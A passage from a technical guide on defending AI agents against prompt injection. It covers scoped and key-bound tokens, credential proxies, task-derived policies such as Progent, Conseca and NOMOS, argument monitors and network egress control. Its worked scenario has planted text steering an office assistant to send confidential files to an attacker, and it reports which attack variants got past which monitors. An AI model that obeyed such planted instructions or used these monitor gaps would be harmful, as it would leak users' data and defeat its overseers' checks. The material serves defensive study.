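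Short expiry alone doesn't undo the accumulation. Clients often hold a *refresh token*, a credential for getting new access tokens without asking the user again, and a renewed token normally has the same scopes. Expiry helps only if the client requests fewer scopes when it renews, which OAuth allows. Ana's earlier approval stays in place, so the client can request the other scopes again when a later task needs them.

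A better remedy is to use a separate token for each task. At 16:00, the software would use a token with only `files.read`, even if an earlier task's sharing token were still valid. The software has to choose the token based on what Ana asked for, because if it chose whichever token the assistant's proposed call needed, the assistant would effectively have all three scopes again.

The company can also require fresh consent for the riskiest operations. If Ana creates two shared links a month, the company can reasonably ask her before each one, but asking before every file read would invite the careless approvals that NIST warns about.

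### Binding a token to a key

The `cnf` claim ties a token to a private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), describe one way to do this:

1. The assistant's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement called a proof. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token's `cnf` claim.
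3. For each request to the file store, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The file store checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the `cnf` claim, and compares the proof with the request.

The main part of a proof looks like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://files.corp.example/",
  "iat": 1793000120,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3D..."
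}
```

Here `jti` is a unique identifier that lets the server detect a repeated proof, `htm` and `htu` are the request's method and address, and `ath` is a hash of the token.

If the translation firm forwards the assistant's token and proof to the file store, the proof contains the firm's address, and the firm can't sign a new one without the assistant's key. The attack fails even if the file store doesn't check audiences. Fett and colleagues consider key binding the more robust defence against such replays, because audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. Key binding also prevents someone who finds a file-store token in the assistant's logs from using it at the file store, which audience checks can't do.

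*Mutual TLS* does the same job when the software opens an encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) has the client present one too and puts its hash in the token's `cnf` claim. The file store accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. The assistant could use its SPIRE certificate, but would need a new token each time that certificate changed.

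Both methods depend on the service to enforce them. A file store that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the `cnf` claim and accept the token from anyone. The private key also has to stay secret, since an attacker who copies both the key and the token can use them anywhere.

A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its contents. MCP sends different tool calls as POST requests to the same address, so the proof does not show whether the assistant is searching for a report or opening a contract. An attacker who can run code inside the client doesn't need to copy the key, because the client will sign proofs for them. Fett and colleagues treat this as an attack DPoP cannot prevent. A compromised agent poses the same problem even if the attacker runs no code, because the agent's software signs a valid proof for every call it sends.

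### Keeping the token outside the sandbox

The software around Ana's assistant already hides the tokens from the model. Hiding them is harder when an agent runs its own programs, because those programs may be able to read any token stored in the same environment. A broker or proxy outside that environment can hold the token and add it to outgoing requests.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes such a design, which the company released in April. The agent runs in a sandbox, and a small program outside it handles the sandbox's web requests. For Ana's assistant, that program could look like this:

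```js
class OfficeAssistant extends Sandbox {
  static outboundByHost = {
    "files.corp.example": async (request, env, ctx) => {
      const token = await env.KEYS.get(ctx.containerId);
      const outgoing = new Request(request);
      outgoing.headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${token}`);
      return fetch(outgoing);
    }
  };
}
```

The code in the sandbox sends a request without a credential. The proxy looks up the token for that sandbox, adds it and forwards the request. Each sandbox can have its own token, so Ana's assistant and Ben's don't have to share one.

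Cloudflare compares this approach with putting an API key in the sandbox, where the agent could leak it, and with giving the agent an identity to exchange for short-lived tokens, which many services don't support. Cloudflare sells the product and reports no security tests, but the main guarantee follows from the design, since a program can't reveal a token it never receives. The guarantee assumes that the sandbox can't reach the key store and that the service never returns the token in a reply.

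The proxy also makes the token easier to use, because it adds the credential to any request that code in the sandbox sends to the file store. Cloudflare shows how to allow only GET requests, which normally just read data. That rule would block MCP's tool calls, which use POST, so a proxy for Ana's assistant would have to inspect the calls themselves.

### Theft and misuse in place

Key binding and brokers prevent someone from taking a token and using it elsewhere, but they do not prevent a compromised agent from making harmful calls through its own software. Only limits on operations and objects restrict those calls.

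In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured misuse under four kinds of authorization. Five small models worked through 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read a planted instruction, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted that request under each kind of authorization, resetting the service in between. The differences in misuse therefore came from the authorization, not from the model choosing differently.

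| Authorization | Harmful requests executed |
|---|---|
| Broad token | 1,649 |
| Token limited to the task's actions and resources | 0 |
| The same limits, with DPoP | 0 |
| The same limits, checked by a separate policy program | 0 |

The models produced 6,374 valid decisions after reading the planted text, and 2,054 of them were requests outside the task. The broad token let 1,649 of these requests through, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. The limits let none through, though Hagverdiyev acknowledges that any correctly enforced limit should do the same. The limits also refused none of the 2,463 requests that the tasks permitted, which is more informative.

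DPoP blocked no additional harmful requests here because the task limits had already stopped them all. Hagverdiyev did not test DPoP with a broad token, but its proofs would have been valid for those 1,649 requests too. In separate checks, the DPoP implementation rejected a stolen token presented without the key.

The researcher wrote each task's limits by hand, and an owner would have to produce them for every new request. Limits on actions and resources also can't stop an agent from repeating a permitted call. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The service would need a record of the first payment to refuse the second.

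### Expiry and revocation

When the company discovers a compromise, it can revoke the assistant's tokens, but revocation may not take effect at once. According to Campbell and colleagues, a service can validate a self-contained token locally, using its signature and claims, or query the authorization server for the token's current state. A service that only checks locally won't detect a revocation, so it will accept the token until it expires.

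Suppose an attacker compromises the assistant at 10:04 and copies its current token, which has no `cnf` claim. The company revokes the assistant's access at 10:17 but leaves its software running. Either the token lasts an hour from 10:00, or each token lasts five minutes and the assistant gets a new one every five minutes.

| Token lifetime and check | The copied token works until | The compromised assistant has access until |
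|---|---|---|
| One hour, local check | 11:00 (56 minutes) | 11:00 (56 minutes) |
| Five minutes, local check | 10:05 (1 minute) | 10:20 (16 minutes) |
| One hour, authorization server asked each time | 10:17 (13 minutes) | 10:17 (13 minutes) |

Short-lived tokens are very effective against a single theft, because here the stolen token expires before anyone notices the theft. They help less against misuse in place, because the software keeps renewing them until the company revokes the refresh token at 10:17. The last access token, issued at 10:15, stays valid for another three minutes after that. Shutting down the software as well would end misuse in place immediately but would not affect the copied token.

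Checking every request with the authorization server makes revocation immediate. It also adds a network round trip to each file read and makes the file store unavailable whenever the authorization server is down.

None of these arrangements helps much if the attacker works quickly. At one file per second, the compromised assistant can read all 120 files in the finance folder in two minutes. Narrowing the token's scope would protect more of those files than revoking it sooner.

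Revoking a token also doesn't undo what an agent did with it. If Ana's assistant created a public link to the folder, the link may keep working after the token expires. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes another authorization check when a permitted call returns a new resource or party with its own authority. Such a check could refuse the link or give it an expiry date.

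### Deriving permissions from the task

Sharma and colleagues have built a system called PAuth, in which each service works out from the user's request which calls to expect. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. A language model at Chase translates it into a small program, and ordinary software extracts the part that concerns the transfer:

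```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(user_chase, user_citi, balance / 4)
```

Sharma and colleagues call this an *NL (natural language) slice*. Chase's model receives only the signed task and the tool descriptions, so an instruction planted in a file or web page can't reach it.

Chase still needs the real balance but can't trust the agent to report it, so Citi returns the figure in a signed *envelope* that also records which call produced it. If the envelope contains $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi account. It asks the user to approve a payment of $301, or a payment of $300 to anyone else. This comparison is deterministic, although the translation that produced the rule is not.

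The evaluation of PAuth used 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition. When the tasks spelled out every value, PAuth authorized all 100 without asking the user. With the original wording it authorized 71, because the other 29 left values unstated or referred to the contents of a file or message. The paper counts all 634 deviating calls as "blocked" in both versions, but this means that PAuth asked the user to approve them, so a user who approved every prompt would still let them through.

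The deviating calls tested the comparison more than the translation, and nobody tried to write a task that the model would mistranslate. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. An error would usually make a service ask about a legitimate call, because the service refuses anything that no rule permits. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the type of task.

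PAuth requires more from services than OAuth does. Each service must run a language model and read the user's request, or sit behind a trusted proxy that does both. Services must also keep sessions separate, or an agent could replay a call from an earlier session. The user also has to read each task carefully before signing it.

Ana's own request would fit this system only in part. The mail service could work out from the request that the email must go to Ben, so it would ask Ana to approve any email to the attacker's address. But no service can calculate in advance what a model will write in a summary. PAuth represents such text with a placeholder that no actual value matches, so the mail service would ask Ana to approve the genuine email as well. She would then have to read it and notice whether it included anything from the pending contracts.

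## Tool allowlists and checks on arguments

Few services can limit a token to one recipient or one message, but the company can enforce such limits without the mail service's support, using the monitor at step 3 of the loop. An allowlist shrinks P in the bound, the set of calls that the policy permits, while narrower tokens shrink C, the set that services accept.

### Hiding tools and refusing calls

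The software can apply an allowlist before the model runs, by leaving the descriptions of unlisted tools out of the prompt, or after the model proposes a call, by refusing to execute it if the tool is not on the list.

Leaving a tool's description out of the prompt makes the prompt shorter and the model less likely to pick the wrong tool, but it doesn't enforce the allowlist. An attacker who knows the tool's name can still get the model to call it, so the software also needs to check calls at execution, as Uppala's proxy does. Using the same list for the prompt and the check is worthwhile because the model wastes fewer steps on calls that the software will refuse.

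When the system described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) refuses a tool call, its rules can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the model an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task. The error is the default, so Ana still gets her summary after the software blocks the theft.

The check also has to cover every tool. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent's code but misses any tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by adding Progent to the agent as a library.

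### From tool names to arguments

Ana's task needs `search_files`, `read_file` and `send_email`, so an allowlist of tool names has to include them. Stealing the salary list requires only `read_file` and `send_email`, so the allowlist doesn't block any of the theft, although it would stop the assistant from deleting files.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a tool filter on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. A model chose the tools each task needed, and software removed the rest. The filter cut attack success from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 79.2% to 58.3%. According to Shi and colleagues, such filters do badly on both counts because they ignore arguments. They must either remove a tool completely, which can break the task, or leave it open to any use, including an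 attacker's.

Rules on arguments avoid this choice. Suppose the developer gives `send_email` an `attachments` argument. Ana has asked for one summary to go to Ben, so the software can permit one message, to Ben alone, with nothing attached. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, the rule could look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
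  resource == Mailbox::"ana@corp.example"
)
when {
  context.recipients == ["ben@corp.example"] &&
  context.attachments == 0 &&
  context.sent_for_this_task == 0
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Progent's own language works the same way:

`allowed(c) = (some allow rule matches c) ∧ (no forbid rule matches c)`

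The assistant's software has to supply the three `context` values. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no count of earlier ones, so the software must record each message. It should do this before sending the message, because otherwise two calls proposed together could both be evaluated with a count of zero.

The recipient condition stops the theft. It also stops an attacker from redirecting the email by planting a false new address for Ben, provided that the software takes his address from Ana or the company directory and not from a file the assistant has read. The limit on messages keeps the assistant from flooding Ben's inbox. The ban on attachments is weaker than it seems, because the assistant can still paste a contract into the body of the email. None of the conditions restricts the content of the summary, so a compromised assistant can still send Ben false figures.

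### Four levels of checking

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four monitors of increasing strictness. Applied to Ana's email, the levels would look like this:

| Level | Rule | What a compromised assistant can send |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | `send_email` is on the list | Anything to anyone |
| Simple argument checks | The text in `to` looks like a company address | Anything to a colleague, or to an outsider whose address fools the comparison |
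| Checks on normalised arguments | Every address in `to`, once parsed, belongs to `corp.example` | Anything to any colleague |
| Permissions derived from the task | The only recipient is Ben | Anything to Ben |

The study's strictest monitor also had a rule against sending out confidential data, so its results do not come from task permissions alone.

### Why matching raw strings is fragile

The monitor and the tool each interpret the same argument. One file can have several valid paths, and one string can contain several email addresses. If the monitor compares characters while the tool resolves the path or parses the addresses, the monitor may approve one action and the tool may carry out another.

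Normalising an argument means converting it to a standard form before checking it. A careful monitor does this in four steps:

1. It parses the string into a structure, such as a list of addresses or a full file path.
2. It refuses anything that it cannot parse completely.
3. It compares the parsed values with the policy.
4. It passes those parsed values to the tool, not the original string, so that the tool has nothing left to reinterpret.

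Text patterns can easily accept more than intended. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) includes a rule that a model wrote for answering urgent work emails. According to the accompanying explanation, the recipient must be on a list of colleagues, but the pattern accepts other addresses at the same domain. The rule also matches `alice` anywhere in the sender's name, so it would accept `malice`. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are complex and suggest a language with simpler comparisons.

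Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with file numbers. Their monitor treated a file as one the user had named if its number appeared in the request. In one test, the monitor blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked it to delete. The agent then deleted file 1, and the monitor allowed it because the request contained a numbered list, which included the number 1.

### Thirty-three attack variants against four monitors

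Aljumaily and colleagues built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including ones for sending email, deleting files and changing the settings of industrial equipment. They wrote attacks that varied both the planted text and the arguments of a call. A separate program decided whether the user's request authorized each call, based on the call's effects.

Thirty-three variants had an unauthorized effect when nothing blocked them. The researchers ran these through each monitor's code without a language model. They also simulated complete attacks, using assumed probabilities that a model would obey. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that achieved at least one unauthorized effect.

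| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Simulated attacker with up to 25 attempts | Simulated compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 27 | 85% | 92% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 85% | 92% |
| Normalised arguments | 6 | 31% | 62% |
| Task permissions | 1 | 8% | 23% |

Simple checks blocked nearly half of the variants, but they did no better than a list of names against a persistent attacker, who needs only one variant to work. The result was 15% for both simple and normalised checks when the attacker made a single attempt without varying the arguments. A developer who tests only with ordinary attacks could therefore conclude that normalising is unnecessary.

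The attacks that got past task permissions used permitted actions, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email the user had asked for. On the study's harm scale from 0 to 10, a compromised model averaged 0.69 behind this monitor and 10 with no defence. But the scale rates each tool rather than what the agent does with it, so any unauthorized file write scores 3, even a false pressure report that could do much more harm in a real plant.

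The researchers also note that the strictest monitor permits exactly the actions their judging program counts as authorized. This partly explains its near-zero results. A real company has no such list of correct answers to copy.

### Runs with two small models

Aljumaily and colleagues then replaced the simulated model with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those in current commercial agents. The researchers ran each combination of model and defence through 156 episodes with an attack and 78 without.

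| Defence | 1.5B proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded | 7B proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool names | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Normalised arguments | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
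| Task permissions, marked text and a detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the strictest monitor, the models proposed the attacker's call about as often as before, but the software rarely executed it. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 episodes with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. All 14 successes came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The monitor limited successful attacks to that task, but how often they succeeded there depended on the model. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, the larger model wrote the false statement in all 12 episodes of that task.

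Simple and normalised checks scored almost the same because the planted attacks were static and did not vary the form of the arguments. These runs therefore do not test the difference found with the 33 variants.

The detector's result weakens the case for monitors. The detector marked untrusted text and asked the same Qwen model whether it contained an attack. On the larger model, it stopped every attack, while the strictest monitor let through 7.7%. A detector can flag an instruction to falsify a report, but a rule that permits the report won't block it. The researchers' simulation had assumed that, with enough repeated attempts, every attack would succeed against such defences. In the real data, the estimated success rate after ten attempts was 38% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger one.

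But nobody tuned these attacks against the detector, and the work of Nasr and colleagues suggests that tuning matters a great deal. Even for static attacks, zero successes in 156 episodes are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. No attack succeeded on either model when the monitor and detector were combined, which supports using both. The smaller model, though, completed 44% of its attack-free tasks with both defences, compared with 71% with the monitor alone.

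With no defence, the smaller model completed 50% of tasks. The monitor raised this figure because the model often made unauthorized calls even when no one was attacking it, and when the monitor refused a call, the model could try again. The larger model completed 99% with or without the monitor.

### When rules are missing

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated incomplete policies by leaving out rules at random. The table shows the average harm from a compromised model behind the strictest monitor:

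| Chance that each rule is present | Average harm, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 20% | 7.60 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

A missing rule does more harm here because it leaves an action unrestricted. Cedar refuses by default, so a missing `permit` only blocks legitimate work. A missing condition inside a `permit` is more dangerous. If the administrator forgets the line about recipients in the Cedar rule, the rule no longer limits who can receive email, but legitimate email still goes through, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

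### Who writes the policy

The assistant's developer knows what each argument does but not which data Ana's company considers confidential. An administrator knows the company's rules but can't predict what Ana will ask for. Ana knows what she wants, but she won't write a Cedar policy every time she sends an email. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often underspecify their requests.

One solution is for developers and administrators to write permanent rules and for a model to write the rules for each task. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, supports this with generic policies, which it checks first. If a generic policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, that decision is final. Otherwise, the rules for the task apply.

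This order prevents a badly written task rule from overriding a company's bans, but it also lets the company's permissions override a task's limits. If the administrator allows `read_file` for every file, a task rule that limits the assistant to the quarterly report has no effect. Administrators should therefore use permanent rules mainly for bans and leave most permissions to task rules.

### Writing rules from the request

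Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request. A language model receives the request, the tool documentation and context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and address book. It returns a rule for each tool, with a short explanation a person can read. Ordinary software then enforces the rules for the rest of the task. The model that writes the rules never receives the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted there cannot change the rules.

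The choice of trusted context affects both accuracy and safety. If the model sees the company's address book, it can write a rule for Ben's exact address. The prototype also trusts file names, which would be risky for Ana's assistant because a supplier may have named the document it sent. Tsai and Bagdasarian note a similar risk with email addresses, which are long enough to contain instructions.

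They tested the prototype on 20 invented office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed rule against deleting | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed rule against changing anything | 0.0 |

For the security test, the researchers planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to a colleague. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. The fixed rule against deleting did not stop the forwarding. These results are encouraging, but the test used only one planted message, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

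Conseca works poorly when the request does not specify the action. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email says, the policy model cannot determine which tools or recipients to allow, because it must not read the email. Its policy may therefore be too narrow for the task or broad enough to help an attacker. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it cannot limit the number of messages the assistant sends.

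### Changing the rules during a task

Progent deals with unpredictable tasks by letting a model revise the policy as the agent works. The process has five steps:

1. A model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need updating. It sees the call but not the result.
3. If an update may be needed, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
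4. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, compares the two policies.
5. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it only removes permissions. If it adds any, Progent asks for approval.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* of P if `A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`. To check this, the solver searches for a call that P′ permits and P denies. If none exists, P′ is a narrowing.

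Suppose the initial policy lets Ana's assistant email only Ben, and the supplier's document causes the policy model to add an outside address. The solver finds that the new policy permits emails the old one did not, so the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless someone approves an addition.

A narrowing can satisfy the guarantee and still be a bad one. If the initial policy allowed all company addresses, the planted text could get the policy model to narrow the list to an accomplice in another department. The solver would accept this, since the accomplice was already on the list. The attacker would gain no new permission, but the email to Ben would fail.

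Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, attack success depended on how they handled changes to the policy:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every addition approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every addition | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, automatic approval reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

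The paper's main figures, 1.0% and 3.9%, come from runs that approved every addition automatically. They show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible rules, and monotonic confinement played no part in them. That guarantee matters when someone can refuse an addition. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo involved an addition, so refusing all additions or having a person review them may be practical.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because planted text in a tool result may loosen the policy and because people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. The solver addresses the first problem if the approver is careful, but it can't detect that an initial policy is too broad because it only compares policies with each other.

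### Compiling a company's written policy

NOMOS starts from a document that many companies already have, such as a page of rules on refunds or payments. A language model, which can run on the company's own computers, extracts candidate rules from each clause five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Ordinary software also checks that each rule can work with the available tools. The finished rules then control tool calls without a model, and each decision takes about three microseconds.

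Structural faults affected 29 of 79 candidate rules in an airline policy and 7 of 53 in a retail policy. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Another model-written rule passed the structural checks but forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that justify them. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

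Other faults make a rule too weak. In the AgentDojo tests, the model attached a rule that reads an argument called `recipient` to tools that have no such argument. For example, the email tool in two of the test sets calls it `recipients`. A `forbid` rule does not apply when the argument it reads is missing, so the software allowed the calls. All 15 successful attacks on the Slack tasks used a gap of this kind. Correcting it stopped them but reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

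With the corrected rules, NOMOS produced these results on AgentDojo:

| Tasks | Attack success, undefended | With NOMOS | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The loss on Slack is large because its legitimate tasks often act on people, channels or links that the agent finds by reading. A rule that permits only targets the user named blocks these along with an attacker's targets. It would also block Ana's request if she asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever reviewed the report.

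AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, knowing what the attacks were meant to do. This is less of a concern in their customer-service tests because that benchmark includes its own policies. In those tests, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Task success did not fall significantly in either case.

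The zero for banking also leaves out some harm. The rules allow payments to anyone in the account's history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent made the payment the attacker had requested but sent it to one of those people instead. The attacker received nothing, but the agent still made a payment the customer hadn't asked for.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks, using an open model from Google for both the agent and the policy. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, compared with zero for NOMOS. Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two requests that asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't say whose account should receive the money. Rules written from such a request cannot specify the recipient, while NOMOS's written policy bans unknown payees however the user words the request. But in one of the two tasks, the real bill was also from an unknown payee, so NOMOS refused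 the legitimate payment.

### Whether a generated policy is deterministic

Conseca, Progent and NOMOS enforce a policy deterministically, but the model that writes the policy may produce different rules on different runs. The main security concern is how an attacker could influence those rules.

| System | When a model writes rules | What the model reads | How planted text could change the rules |
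|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Once per version of the company's policy | The policy document | It can't, unless the attacker can edit the document |
| Conseca | Once per request | The request and trusted context | Through context that the developer wrongly trusts |
| Progent | At the start and during the task | The request, then tool results | By proposing additions, which need approval |

A mistake in a NOMOS rule stays the same until someone corrects it, so the company can find it by testing or review. Conseca may make a new mistake with each request, but its policy model never reads the paragraph an attacker plants, so rewording that paragraph can't make a mistake more likely. With Progent, every document the agent opens can give an attacker another chance. If the system automatically approves additions to the policy, repeated attempts increase the chance of success, just as they do against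 a classifier. If it refuses all additions, the attacker is limited to what the initial policy allowed.

The bound holds even if the generated policy is bad, so someone still has to confirm that the rules match what Ana or the company wanted.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

All of these rules refer to tools by name and argument, and an outside company may control both. An MCP client gets each tool's name, description and list of arguments from the tool server. The server's operator can change the description and arguments after the company using the tool has approved it, and an allowlist of names will still accept the tool.

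The translation firm could change the description of its `translate_text` tool to tell the agent to read the pending contracts first, for consistent terminology. The model has to follow tool descriptions to use tools, so it may well comply. A new optional `context` argument would give the agent somewhere to put the contracts. If the firm renamed an existing argument, a `forbid` rule that reads the old name would stop applying, as in the Slack tests. NOMOS checks argument names when it compiles the rules but not when it loads them later, so it could miss the change.

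Christodorescu and colleagues compare tool descriptions to code that a program loads while running. Web browsers have a defence for this called Subresource Integrity, which lets a site refuse an outside script that has changed since the site's developer approved it. *Version pinning* applies the same idea to tools. When the company approves a tool, the assistant's software stores a record such as this:

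```json
{
  "server": "https://translate.example",
  "tool": "translate_text",
  "definition_sha256": "9f2c41..."
}
```

The last field is a hash of the tool's name, description and arguments. The software recomputes the hash whenever it loads the tool. If the hash has changed, the software withholds the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until someone has reviewed the change. Goswami's agent hash would detect the same change when the agent next asked for a token, but a check in the assistant's own software can detect it before the model reads the new description. The record also includes the server because two servers can offer tools with the same name.

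A tool can change its behavior while its definition, and therefore the hash, stays the same. For example, the translation firm can start storing every text it receives without changing the description. For a tool server that runs on Ana's computer, the company can also pin the program by installing one exact version and checking the hash of its files. The company then has to review updates promptly, or the assistant will keep running code with known flaws. Pinning prevents the publisher from replacing the program, but the approved version can still send whatever it receives to any address that Ana's computer can reach.

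## Network egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses software can contact, and how. In the bound, it determines N, the set of calls the network can deliver. Ana's assistant has so far needed only a short network rule, because the company's own code makes every connection on behalf of a few fixed tools. An agent that runs its own programs needs a stricter boundary.

### Why running code changes the problem

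Suppose the developer adds a `run_code(script)` tool so that the assistant can draw charts. The monitor at step 3 of the loop can allow or refuse a script, but it can't reliably tell from the text where the script will connect, because a script can assemble an address while it runs, download more code or start another program.

A network boundary acts on the connection itself, so nobody has to predict what a script will do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits on the running process. The limits therefore hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, and they also cover any programs it starts.

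OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug. The bug report contains a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but also sends the latest commit message, a developer's note about a code change, to an outside server. A tool allowlist would let the command through because coding agents normally run commands. A network allowlist that omits that server would block the request.

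*Silent Egress* compared prompt-level defences with a domain allowlist. Even with combined prompt-level defences, the agent leaked data in 56.7% of attacks. With the allowlist, it attempted a leak in every attack, and the network layer blocked every attempt. This result follows from the design, since the attacker's domain was clearly outside the list. The paper warns that adaptive attackers may use other encodings or channels.

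### The parts of the boundary

The boundary starts with an isolated environment that has no default route, the path a computer normally uses to reach addresses outside its own network. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a set of network connections with no link to the real network. On macOS, the system's Seatbelt framework by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy.

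That proxy is the sandbox's only route to the network. It runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't alter it. Settings such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct programs to the proxy, but a program that ignores them still can't bypass it.

The proxy permits listed destinations and refuses the rest. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, used a fixed list of 205 domains. A list can also restrict the HTTP method, for example by allowing GET requests but not POST. In Codex, the wildcard `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` covers both.

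Name resolution is the lookup that turns a domain name into a numeric address. A lookup can carry data out of the sandbox, as the `ping` flaw in Claude Code showed, so sandboxed code should not be able to make one. The proxy should look up a name only after finding it on the allowlist.

After resolving a permitted domain name, the proxy has to check the resulting address, because the domain's owner can point the name at an internal machine. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the cloud credential address `169.254.169.254`. It still connects to private company ranges such as `10.0.0.0/8`, which Codex blocks by default.

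In a *DNS rebinding* attack, a hostname resolves to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to an internal one when the connection opens. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's check as best-effort. To fully prevent the attack, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it checked.

Logs should record each connection attempt, including refused ones. A useful entry would contain the time, sandbox, destination, decision and amount of data. Cloudflare shows how its proxy can log a request's method and address before refusing it. Codex doesn't export logs unless the owner turns this on.

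If the list contains only the file store, the boundary treats a script's attempts like this:

| What the script tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Contact `files.corp.example` through the proxy | The proxy connects |
| Contact `attacker.example` through the proxy | The proxy refuses, usually with error 403 |
| Connect directly to the attacker's numeric address | The connection fails because there is no route |
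| Look up a name that contains a secret | The lookup fails because no name server is reachable |

An owner should test the boundary before trusting it. *Permission Denied* ran three kinds of probe before each agent started. Direct probes tried forbidden operations, adversarial probes tried to bypass the rules, and enablement probes confirmed that permitted operations still worked.

Egress rules can also change during a task. Codex's cloud version gives setup scripts full internet access to install software. Before the agent starts, it removes configured secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access.

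### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. A program asks the proxy for a connection to a named host and then encrypts everything it sends through that connection. What the proxy can check depends on whether it decrypts the traffic:

| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port the program asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Time, duration and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
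| Method and path | No | Yes |
| Account or token | No | Yes |
| Contents | No | Yes |

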